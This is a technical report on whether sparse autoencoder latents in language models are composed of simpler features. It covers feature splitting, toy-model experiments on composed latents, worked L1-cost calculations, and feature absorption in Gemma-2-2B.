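# Are sparse autoencoder latents composed? Evidence from meta-SAEs and latent co-occurrence in language models

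## What is an SAE latent, and what would make it composed?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each entry in the list is a latent. People can recognise the meaning of many latents from the text that activates them. For example, one responds to Arabic script, another to DNA sequences, and another to mentions of Albert Einstein. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can follow, have often treated latents as the model's basic concepts. But a latent with a clear meaning may still have parts. The Einstein latent might combine simpler directions for science, fame and Germany, and a shorter or longer list might combine them differently.

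### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. These numbers are the model's activations. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the vector that runs through the whole network has 768 numbers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream because each layer adds its output to it.

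*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the picture behind SAEs. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ and directions $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions, by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles. Each active feature then looks like faint activity in many others, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

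Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks with synthetic data, and were unsure how much would carry over to real networks. They also considered three working definitions of "feature" without firmly committing to any. The lack of a settled definition is still a problem, because nobody has an agreed list of a language model's features to check an SAE against.

Single neurons were the first candidates for units of analysis, but many turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, would explain such neurons, because features would have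 to share them. Much of the field therefore stopped interpreting neurons one by one and began to look for directions that combine several neurons.

Some researchers now dispute that step. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its classic examples of polysemantic neurons. He estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts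 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons promotes the word "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so it has unrelated triggers but a single effect.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The outcome will affect how much anyone needs SAEs, but it does not settle whether SAE latents have parts.

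### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector into a list of latent activations, and a decoder, which turns that list back into a vector. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the encoder computes

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}} + \mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x})$$

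and the decoder uses the result to compute

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activation vector of $n$ numbers, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The vector $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ has $m$ numbers, one for each latent. $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$ are the encoder and decoder matrices, $\mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ are constant vectors called biases, and $\sigma$ is an activation function whose outputs are never negative and mostly zero. A latent is active on a token when its entry in $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ is above zero.

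Written out latent by latent, the reconstruction is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The decoder direction of latent $i$ is $\mathbf{d}_i$, column $i$ of the decoder matrix. The encoder weights determine when the latent is active and how strongly, and the decoder direction is what it then adds to the reconstruction.

The number $m$ is the dictionary size, or width. It usually exceeds $n$, often many times over, and with more directions than dimensions countless different sums give the same vector. Training therefore has to favour sums with few terms. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has the form

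$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. $\mathcal{S}$ penalizes using many latents or large activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A higher $\lambda$ gives sparser sums and worse reconstructions. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, with weight $\alpha$, is an auxiliary term that some designs use to revive latents that have stopped firing.

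L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. One of the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small has 49,152 latents and an L0 of about 42. For a typical token, it replaces 768 activation values with about 42 active latents and their strengths.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep L0 low. The early ones use an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all latent activations. Gradient-based training can reduce this sum directly, whereas L0 is a count and provides no useful gradient. But the L1 penalty also weakens latents that ought to be active, which harms the reconstruction. An SAE could also halve the penalty without changing its output by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each decoder direction at length one.

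Instead of using the penalty, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero, so every token gets the same number of latents however complicated its content is. BatchTopK keeps the $b \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $b$ tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. After training, it uses a fixed threshold instead of comparing activations within the batch. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, passes activations above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its training penalises L0 directly, using an approximation because L0 has no useful gradient, but its designers cannot simply choose the L0 in advance.

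To compare latents, within one SAE or between two, researchers mostly use the cosine similarity of their decoder directions:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

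### One concept, several parts

In this report, a "feature" is something the language model represents, or something an experimenter has planted in synthetic data, while a "latent" is an entry in the SAE's dictionary. Older papers, including the one by Bricken and colleagues, use "feature" for both, which obscures the question of whether latents correspond to what the model represents. Training doesn't guarantee that they do, because the loss depends only on how closely the SAE reconstructs its input and how few latents it uses.

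The terms "monosemantic" and "atomic" are also easy to confuse. A latent is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept, and atomic if it can't be decomposed into simpler units of the same kind. A latent that fires only on red triangles is monosemantic, because "red triangle" is a single coherent concept, but it has two parts, a colour and a shape.

Latents are usually tested for monosemanticity. Bricken and colleagues, for example, examined a latent for Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. When they switched the latent off, the model's predictions for Arabic tokens got worse. This is good evidence that the latent has one meaning and that the model uses it. But a "red triangle" latent could pass the same tests, so evidence that latents are interpretable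 does not settle whether they are composed of parts.

### Canonical units and feature splitting

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it includes everything the model represents) and atomic (none of its units can be broken down further). Many researchers had hoped to find such a set.

Leask and colleagues tested completeness with SAE stitching, in which they add latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, or swap them for some of its own, and measure the reconstruction. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was incomplete. They tested atomicity with a meta-SAE, a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first, to see whether those directions are sums of a few simpler ones.

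Testing for uniqueness requires comparing dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues did this early on with two small language models that differed only in their random starting weights and in the text sampled for their SAEs. They matched each latent in one model's dictionary with the latent in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons, so the dictionaries overlapped considerably but were far from identical. Bricken and colleagues recognised that the difference is hard to interpret, because the two models may have learned different features or the two SAEs may have divided the same features differently.

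Varying the dictionary size gave the first sign that such divisions are not fixed. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width on the same model and counted the latents for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data with 64 printable characters. With 512 latents, one fired on all base64 text. With 4,096, there were three base64 latents. One fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary ASCII text, a pattern the researchers recognized only after noticing that the latent responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. With 16,384 latents, there were many more for base64. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting, though this report uses "latents" for what splits.

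The "digits in base64" latent may be a finer feature that the narrow dictionary had no room for, or it may be the old base64 latent combined with a general one for digits. Bricken and colleagues traced latents for mathematical and scientific prose through dictionaries of three widths and found that latents could merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next larger one. We would expect merging if some latents in larger dictionaries were combinations.

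In 2023 Bricken and colleagues favoured the reading in terms of finer features. They conjectured that an SAE with unlimited width would return an idealised set of "true features", and that a smaller dictionary describes the same features at lower resolution. The choice of width would then matter little, since a narrow SAE would still give a usable summary. But they also wrote that some features might be continuous families with no unique description as a finite list of directions, in which case there might be no correct number of features to find. Later researchers could still test the conjecture, because it implies that larger dictionaries should come closer to atomic units.

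### A composed latent or a compositional code?

"Composition" has two nearly opposite senses in this literature. Leask and colleagues illustrate them with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates both "blue" and "square". This is a compositional code, in which several latents express the meaning by firing together. A larger SAE might have nine latents, one for each pairing of colour and shape, so the same input activates only "blue square". These are composed latents, meaning single latents whose directions combine several features.

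*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) takes this example from a 1989 paper on neural coding by Thorpe and calls the one-unit-per-pairing scheme a local code. For ten colours and ten shapes, a local code needs a hundred units, while the compositional code needs twenty. But the local code is more flexible, because a later neuron can pick out any set of pairings, such as black circles and white triangles without black triangles or white circles. Olah warns anyone looking for parts that a simple linear classifier could easily read "red" off a local code, even though no unit in it stands for red.

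In terms of vectors, the composed latent's direction is roughly the sum of the two simpler ones:

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{blue square}} \approx a\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{blue}} + b\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{square}}$$

with positive weights $a$ and $b$. Where the sum is exact, both dictionaries can rebuild a blue square equally well, and they differ only in width and L0. If the parts are at right angles and equally strong, the composed direction has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, with each. A latent that lies close to two or more latents of a smaller dictionary is therefore a candidate for a composed one.

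It is only a candidate, because directions can be close for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues suggested that latents which lead the model to similar predictions will have similar directions. For instance, several latents that fire on full stops in different contexts may all make a new capitalised word more likely.

A latent may look composed to a person and still match a single feature of the model. In one of their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics texts. Perhaps the model represents the word and the subject separately and the L1 penalty led the SAE to combine them, or perhaps the model itself has a dedicated feature. With separate features, the model would have to add its predictions for words that follow "the" to its predictions for words common in physics. A dedicated feature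 would let it predict the nouns that follow "the" in a physics text more precisely. Bricken and colleagues thought the second explanation was probably true to some extent. If so, splitting that latent into "the" and "physics" would misdescribe how the model represents them, even though it would describe the latent's meaning correctly.

Evidence about composed latents should be kept separate from evidence about compositional codes, in which several latents together represent an input. When a meta-SAE splits one latent's direction into parts, the result concerns that latent alone, not which others are active with it. Co-occurrence, where two latents are active on the same token, is evidence about the code. If "blue" and "square" latents regularly fire together on blue squares, the dictionary has kept the two features apart. This counts against either latent being composed, but anyone who reads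 only one of them will miss part of what the model represents. A dictionary can contain both arrangements, such as a composed "blue square" latent that fires alongside a separate "large" latent.

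## Why might sparse training produce composed latents?

Separate "blue" and "square" latents reconstruct a blue square as well as a single "blue square" latent does, so the reconstruction term of the loss is the same for both. The sparsity term is lower for the single latent, because only one latent is active instead of two. If this difference is large enough, training can produce composed latents even where the model represents colour and shape separately.

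### One active latent instead of two

Suppose the features for "blue" and "square" lie at right angles and each is present with strength 1. An SAE with a separate unit-length decoder direction for each feature activates both latents at 1, which adds 2 to the L1 penalty. The sum of the two vectors has length $\sqrt{2}$, so a composed latent along that sum needs an activation of about 1.41. Using the composed latent halves the number of active latents and cuts the L1 penalty by 29%.

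Composed latents require a wider dictionary. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, counted six atomic latents or nine composed ones for three colours and three shapes, an example that Leask and colleagues later illustrated. In general, $n$ values of one property and $m$ of another require $n + m$ atomic latents or $n \times m$ composed ones. For a model with features for 1,000 words and 50 subjects, an SAE would need 1,050 atomic latents or 50,000 composed ones. All those pairs would fit in an SAE with 100,000 latents but not in one with 5,000. If this argument is right, wider dictionaries should show more composition.

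Each additional property multiplies the number of composed latents but only adds to the number of atomic ones. Olah considers compositional codes easier to interpret because a person can study the parts instead of every combination. Smith notes that an SAE of unlimited width could learn one latent per datapoint. He compares this to a Borges character who gives every number its own name and so loses the number system.

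### Common pairs against rare features

Demian Till (2024) had made the incentive argument in more detail some months earlier, in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*. Till imagines a model with three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. We would like one latent per feature. Till argues that training might instead produce one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for both together, with no latent for feature 3.

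A short calculation, which is this report's own, shows how rare feature 3 has to be. Let all strengths be 1 and all directions perpendicular, and let feature 3 occur only by itself. Features 1 and 2 occur together on a share $p_{12}$ of inputs, and feature 3 occurs on a share $p_3$. Leaving out feature 3 adds a squared error of 1 to each of its inputs and saves the penalty $\lambda$ there. The combined latent saves $\lambda(2 - \sqrt{2})$ on each input with both common features. The dictionary with the combined latent has the lower loss when

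$$p_3(1 - \lambda) < 0.59\,\lambda\,p_{12}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, omitting feature 3 is worthwhile only if it is about 15 times rarer than the pair. A stronger penalty makes omission worthwhile for less rare features. Till doubted that any value of $\lambda$ would avoid the problem, because a weak penalty would bring back the polysemantic units that SAEs are meant to replace.

The saving also requires the separate latents to stay off when the combined one is active. Readers of Till's post worked out how an encoder could do this. Suppose feature 1 is at $(1, 0)$ and feature 2 is at $(0, 1)$, and the three latents have encoder weights $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, with a bias of −1 on the last. Then feature 1 alone activates only the first latent, feature 2 alone only the second, and the two together only the third. The decoder directions are still feature 1, feature 2 and their sum,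 so the first two latents' encoder weights differ from their decoder directions. The bias suits feature strengths near 1. If both features are present at half strength, all three latents stay off. The argument is therefore most convincing for features that are either on or off, or whose strengths rise and fall together.

Widening the dictionary may not solve the problem. A fourth latent could represent feature 3, but if the proportions of features 1 and 2 vary, it may reduce the loss more by representing another mixture of those two. Till expected a real model to have a great many such mixtures, differing only slightly in meaning.

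Till thought this explained the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues had found. Suppose the model has separate features for the word "the", mathematical prose, topology and abstract algebra. A narrow SAE would learn "'the' in mathematical prose", because that combination is common. A wider one would have room for "'the' in topology" and "'the' in abstract algebra". Bricken and colleagues had taken such latents as a sign that wider dictionaries come closer to the true features. Till's account predicts the same latents but implies that wider dictionaries move further from the true features, so observing feature splitting doesn't show which explanation is right.

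One of Till's readers found that the latents of an SAE trained on layer 10 of GPT-2 small lay much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions do. Composed latents that share a part would produce this pattern, but so would separate features that lead the model to similar predictions, which is how Bricken and colleagues explained close directions.

### Two sets of two features

We have no list of a language model's true features, so Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) studied a network whose features they had chosen themselves. Their paper, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, reduces Olah's idea of coloured shapes to the smallest case, with features $x_1$ and $x_2$ in one set and $y_1$ and $y_2$ in the other. Every input has exactly one feature from each set, and the four possible pairs are equally likely.

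A small network of the kind that Elhage and colleagues had used compresses these four numbers into two and then tries to recover them:

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The trained network could place $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite directions along one axis, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ in opposite directions along the other, because two features from the same set never occur together. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the two-number vector $\mathbf{h}$. An SAE with one latent per planted feature would have four decoder directions along the axes, while an SAE with composed latents would have four along the diagonals, one for each pair.

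Anders and colleagues first gave the two features in each input the same strength, drawn at random between 0 and 1. In five training runs with identical settings, every SAE learned diagonal or at least off-axis directions, and only one found even a single planted feature. They then tried a grid of five learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.003, and five weights on the L1 penalty, from 0.01 to 1, but no setting reliably fixed the problem.

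Next they drew the two strengths independently, so the input no longer consisted of four fixed patterns at different scales. The SAEs learned the diagonals more cleanly at almost every setting, although the researchers had expected the change to help them find the planted features. A few runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty did find the planted features, but other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss with diagonal latents.

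Till had proposed penalising latents whose directions are not perpendicular, and Anders and colleagues tested two versions. Penalising the mean cosine similarity changed nothing, because rotating four axis directions onto the diagonals keeps the angles between them, and so the penalty, the same. Penalising the mean absolute cosine similarity gave either the same result or a worse one, in which two latents collapsed onto the same direction. To reach a useful position, one of the collapsed latents would have to pass through 45 degrees, where its absolute similarities to the other three add up to about 2.1 instead of 1.

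This failure is partly due to the layout of the toy network. Opposite directions have an absolute cosine similarity of 1, the same as identical ones, so the penalty also penalizes the arrangement that Anders and colleagues wanted. In a quick trial on a real one-layer language model, reported under Till's post, a similar penalty lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, but this does not show that the latents became atomic.

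In a last experiment by Anders and colleagues, 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. Each single feature made up 18.75% of the data, and each of the four pairs made up 6.25%. More SAEs found the planted features, but many still did not, and neither the learning rate nor the penalty weight showed a consistent effect. The post presents this as the strongest sign of trouble, since many SAEs missed the features even though most inputs contained only one.

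### Were the planted features the right answer?

Readers of the post disputed whether the SAEs had failed. Shehper pointed out that an SAE receives only the vectors $\mathbf{h}$, not the axes that the experimenters had in mind. Infinitely many pairs of perpendicular directions span the same plane, and he called it a success that the SAEs had found four directions that described the data completely.

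A commenter named Lawrence went further and argued that the data themselves favour the diagonals. When the two strengths are equal, every point lies on a diagonal. When they are independent, the points fill a square, whose diagonals he described as the principal directions of the data. He also argued that diagonal latents reconstruct the same points with smaller activations, which lowers the L1 penalty.

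Anders agreed that the true features of the equal-strength data were not the ones he had intended, so the SAEs were not really learning composed features there. He wished he had started with the independent strengths, and after a month of further attempts he no longer thought that two sets of exclusive features were the best way to study the question. But he did not accept that the choice of directions is harmless in a language model. If an SAE learns "the" in context A, "the" in context B and "the" in context C, it is unclear how to recover a feature for "the" from those three.

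The L1 costs can be worked out exactly, again as this report's own calculation. Assume four latents of length one and perfect reconstruction, and let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the two features in an input. Latents along the axes need activations $a$ and $b$. Latents along the diagonals need $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $|a-b|/\sqrt{2}$. The costs are therefore

$$C_{\text{axes}} = a + b, \qquad C_{\text{diagonals}} = \sqrt{2}\,\max(a, b)$$

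A one-layer encoder can compute either set of activations exactly. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages are as follows.

| Input | L1 cost, axes | L1 cost, diagonals | Active latents, axes | Active latents, diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| Two features, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2 | 2 |
| One feature | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |
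| 75% one feature, 25% two with independent strengths | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 2 |

Lawrence is right that when every input contains two features, the diagonals have a lower sparsity penalty than the axes, whether or not the features are equally strong. The average penalty keeps falling as the latents rotate from the axes to the diagonals. He is less accurate in describing the diagonals as principal directions. In both datasets the variance is the same in every direction, so no direction is a principal component in the usual statistical sense. The diagonals matter because the points extend furthest along them, into the corners of the square.

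The square also partly answers Shehper's objection. Its sides are parallel to the planted axes, so the independent-strength data contain information about those axes, and a method that looked for statistically independent directions could recover them. The L1 penalty leads to the corners instead. The objection is stronger for the equal-strength data, where each pair behaves as a single thing that varies only in size.

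When the strengths are independent, the diagonal latents also don't fit well with the idea that "blue" and "square" merge into "blue square". If $x_1$ is stronger than $y_1$, the diagonal dictionary activates its "x₁ with y₁" latent and also its "x₁ with y₂" latent, which cancels the surplus of $y_1$ even though $y_2$ is absent. The diagonal dictionary has smaller activations, but it still uses two active latents per input, as the other dictionary does, and an active latent no longer means that its pair is present.

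### Failures of the loss and failures of training

Single-feature inputs reverse the comparison. If a share $p$ of the data contains one feature and the rest contains two with independent strengths, the average costs are $1 - 0.5p$ for the axes and about $0.943 - 0.236p$ for the diagonals. They are equal at

$$p = \frac{6 - 4\sqrt{2}}{3 - \sqrt{2}} \approx 0.22$$

Above a share of about 22%, the planted features give the lower loss. At 75% their loss is 18% lower, so an SAE that still learned diagonals had missed the best solution. The calculation ignores the reconstruction error caused when the penalty shrinks activations, so it is least accurate for the runs with the heaviest penalty. But the gap at 75% is wide, so those failures look like optimisation problems rather than evidence that sparsity favours composed latents.

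Till had noticed a similar problem in the equal-strength runs. The best solution there has latents exactly on the diagonals, but few of the settings that Anders and colleagues tried came close to it. Till suspected that a network with so few parameters easily gets stuck in poor solutions. The same runs surprised Anders, who reported early signs that larger dictionaries, trained on larger sets of features, got stuck less often.

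If composed latents minimise the loss, better training will only produce more of them, so researchers have to change the loss or the architecture. If they appear because training fails to minimise the loss, more latents or a better optimiser may be enough.

### Spare latents

The toy model of Anders and colleagues leaves out the effect of dictionary size. With two sets of two features, there are four features and four pairs that take one feature from each set, so four latents can represent either the features or the pairs. With two sets of $N$ features, there are $2N$ features and $N^2$ pairs. They expected SAEs to recover the individual features when $N$ is large, because each pair then becomes rare.

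*Broken Latents* (Chanin and Till, 2024) later tested spare capacity directly, with a setup that avoided the dispute about axes. The data had four perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was active on 20% of inputs, independently of the others and always with strength 1, so about 69% of the inputs with any active feature had exactly one. The SAE had eight latents, twice as many as it needed.

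The SAE learned a latent for each of the four features, plus a duplicate of one of them. Two latents never fired. The remaining latent represented features 0 and 1 together, and when both were present it fired while their separate latents stayed off. This is the combined latent that Till had predicted, and it appeared in a setting where the features were independent and the right answer was unambiguous. But the SAE combined only one of the six possible pairs, although it had two unused latents.

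Chanin and Till repeated the experiment with a tied SAE, in which each latent's encoder weights must equal its decoder direction. It learned exactly the four features and left the other four latents inactive. A tied latent cannot easily use negative weights to stay off when a second feature appears, because the same negative weights would enter the reconstruction. So the sparsity penalty favors composed latents, and a separate encoder makes them easier to learn.

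Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a related problem in data made up of two round clouds of points. An ideal SAE would have one latent for each cloud, but they showed that an SAE with enough latents and suitable random weights reaches a lower total loss. This holds for any L1 coefficient, even with unlimited training data. These latents divide a concept into arbitrary pieces instead of joining two concepts, but the result still undermines the assumption that a lower loss means a dictionary closer to the true features.

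### From toy data to language models

The incentive depends on how an SAE enforces sparsity. An L1 penalty favours smaller activations, so it can favour composed directions even when they leave just as many latents active. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs instead limit or penalise the number of active latents. In the two-dimensional example, that number is the same for both dictionaries when the strengths are independent, and any single-feature inputs favour the axes. By this argument, these designs should learn composed latents mainly where features co-occur and their strengths rise and fall together, or where the SAE has too few active latents to represent each feature separately. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that BatchTopK SAEs mix correlated features when their L0, the average number of active latents, is too low, and finds that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 below the right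 value.

Dictionary size matters relative to the number of features, which is unknown for language models. Chanin and Till think that SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features. Spare latents would then be less of a concern than the competition Till describes between common pairs and rare features. Chanin and Till also trained an SAE with only five latents on 20 independent features of different strengths and frequencies. It cleanly learned the five features whose omission would have increased reconstruction error the most, so the shortage of latents alone did not lead to composition.

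SAEs have had mixed results in larger synthetic tests. A reader told Anders that some settings gave perfect results in an earlier experiment by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, which used many more features and dimensions. Anders replied that averaging scores over all features could hide a few strongly correlated ones that the SAE had merged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the planted features. Composition may be one cause, but an SAE can also miss a feature altogether.

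These experiments can't show how many latents of a real SAE are composed, because that depends on how often the model's features occur together and how closely their strengths are linked. We have reason to expect many such links in text, because a word has a meaning, a grammatical role and a subject area all at once, and some features imply others, as "dog" implies "animal". When Chanin and Till made two of the features in their 20-feature data imply a third, the latents for those two also contained fractions of other features, some of them negative, while the other three latents came out clean. These mixtures were less tidy than the pairs in the colour-and-shape example.

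## In what other ways can a latent mix features?

Sparse training can mix two features when one implies the other, an effect called absorption. Every dog is an animal, so one latent for "dog and animal" together and another for all other animals cover every case without any extra latents. By contrast, a dictionary with a "blue square" latent still needs latents for blue things that are not square and square things that are not blue. Latents can also mix features because the dictionary is too small, which is called hedging, or because too few latents are allowed to be active on each token.

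### Absorption, step by step

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call one feature the parent of another, its child, if the parent is present whenever the child is. They made data from four perpendicular features of strength 1 and trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. The parent was present on 25% of inputs and the other three features on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When the child occurred only together with the parent, still on 5% of inputs, two of the latents changed. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post on the same experiment, gives typical activations:

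| Features present | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0.99 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 0 | 1.42 |

In the second row, the parent latent is off even though the parent feature is present. The reconstruction is still correct because the child latent's decoder direction is now the sum of both features, so an activation of 1.42 along it adds each feature at strength 1. As with Till's combined latent, a negative encoder weight keeps the parent latent off. The parent latent's decoder direction is still the parent feature alone.

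Separate latents for these two features would have a total activation of 0.30 on the average input. Absorption reduces this to 0.27 and the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25. The child latent is composed, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each feature. The gap in the other latent sets absorption apart, because that latent would look like a latent for animals but would not activate on dogs.

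The post also reports tests of less rigid pairs. When the parent feature's strength varied slightly, the parent latent fired weakly on some joint inputs, at 0.20 instead of 1, which corrected the amount of the parent feature that the child latent supplied. In another test, 5% of the child feature's occurrences came without the parent. With an L1 coefficient of 0.005, the parent latent still fired on joint inputs, at 0.61. With a coefficient of 0.02, it stayed off, and the child latent fired at 0.70 when only the child feature was present, which added about half a unit of the parent feature even though the parent was absent.

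### A latent for S that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model with a first-letter task, where the right answer is always known. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, to name the first letter of a word, and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, and its weights give a direction for a property such as "starts with S". They used SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind.

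In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a "starts with S" latent. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", which the probe classified correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

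Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other latent, but it had little effect once the S direction was removed from the latent. This is good evidence that the model uses the absorbed part. But that part is small compared with the one in the toy model, where the parent makes up half of the child latent's direction, so a method that splits decoder directions into a few parts could easily miss it.

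Chanin and colleagues then counted such cases among words that the probe classified correctly but that all of the letter's own latents missed. They recorded absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction overlapped at least slightly with the probe's. The rate rose with dictionary width and with sparsity. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including SAEs for two other models. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent fires weakly. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that disrupting co-occurrence patterns in text reduced absorption in two models, which supports the view that co-occurrence causes absorption.

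Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a single latent for the parent replaces the latents for its children. In their model, each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. If $k$ children are present, child latents reconstruct the input exactly with $k$ active latents. A parent latent alone leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$ but saves $k-1$ active latents. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, the parent alone is cheaper when

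$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Trained TopK SAEs switched near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The remaining latent is simpler than the ones it replaces, so a stronger sparsity penalty does not always lead to more composed latents.

### Tied weights and "Broken Latents"

Absorption requires encoder weights that differ from the decoder direction. Tying the encoder to the decoder removed absorption in the toy models, even when ten features shared nine dimensions. But tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still showed something like absorption. In *Broken Latents*, Chanin and Till varied the number of latents to find out why.

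With spare latents, the tied SAE still recovered every feature when one was the parent of two others. It mixed features when it had too few latents. In the 20-feature test, its five latents mainly tracked features 4 to 8, and feature 12 was the parent of features 5 and 7, present whenever either of them was. Feature 12 had no latent of its own, so the latents for features 5 and 7 each included a positive component of feature 12 and a negative component of the other's feature. The negative components probably correct the reconstruction when both children are present, since it would otherwise contain too much of feature 12.

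All five decoder directions were still perpendicular to each other. A short calculation shows how mixed directions can be. Up to their lengths, the two are

$$\mathbf{d}_5 = \mathbf{f}_5 + a\,\mathbf{f}_{12} - b\,\mathbf{f}_7, \qquad \mathbf{d}_7 = \mathbf{f}_7 + a\,\mathbf{f}_{12} - b\,\mathbf{f}_5$$

and their dot product is $a^2 - 2b$, which is zero when $b = a^2/2$. A penalty on latents that are not perpendicular, as Till had once proposed, would therefore not prevent this kind of mixing. The activations did reveal it. Those of a clean latent clustered around one value, while those of a mixed latent had four peaks: high ones when its main feature was present and low ones when only feature 12 was.

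Next, Chanin and Till made feature 6 the parent, the feature whose omission would increase the loss most. The SAE learned only two latents for mixtures of features 5, 6 and 7, and used the freed latent to represent feature 3.

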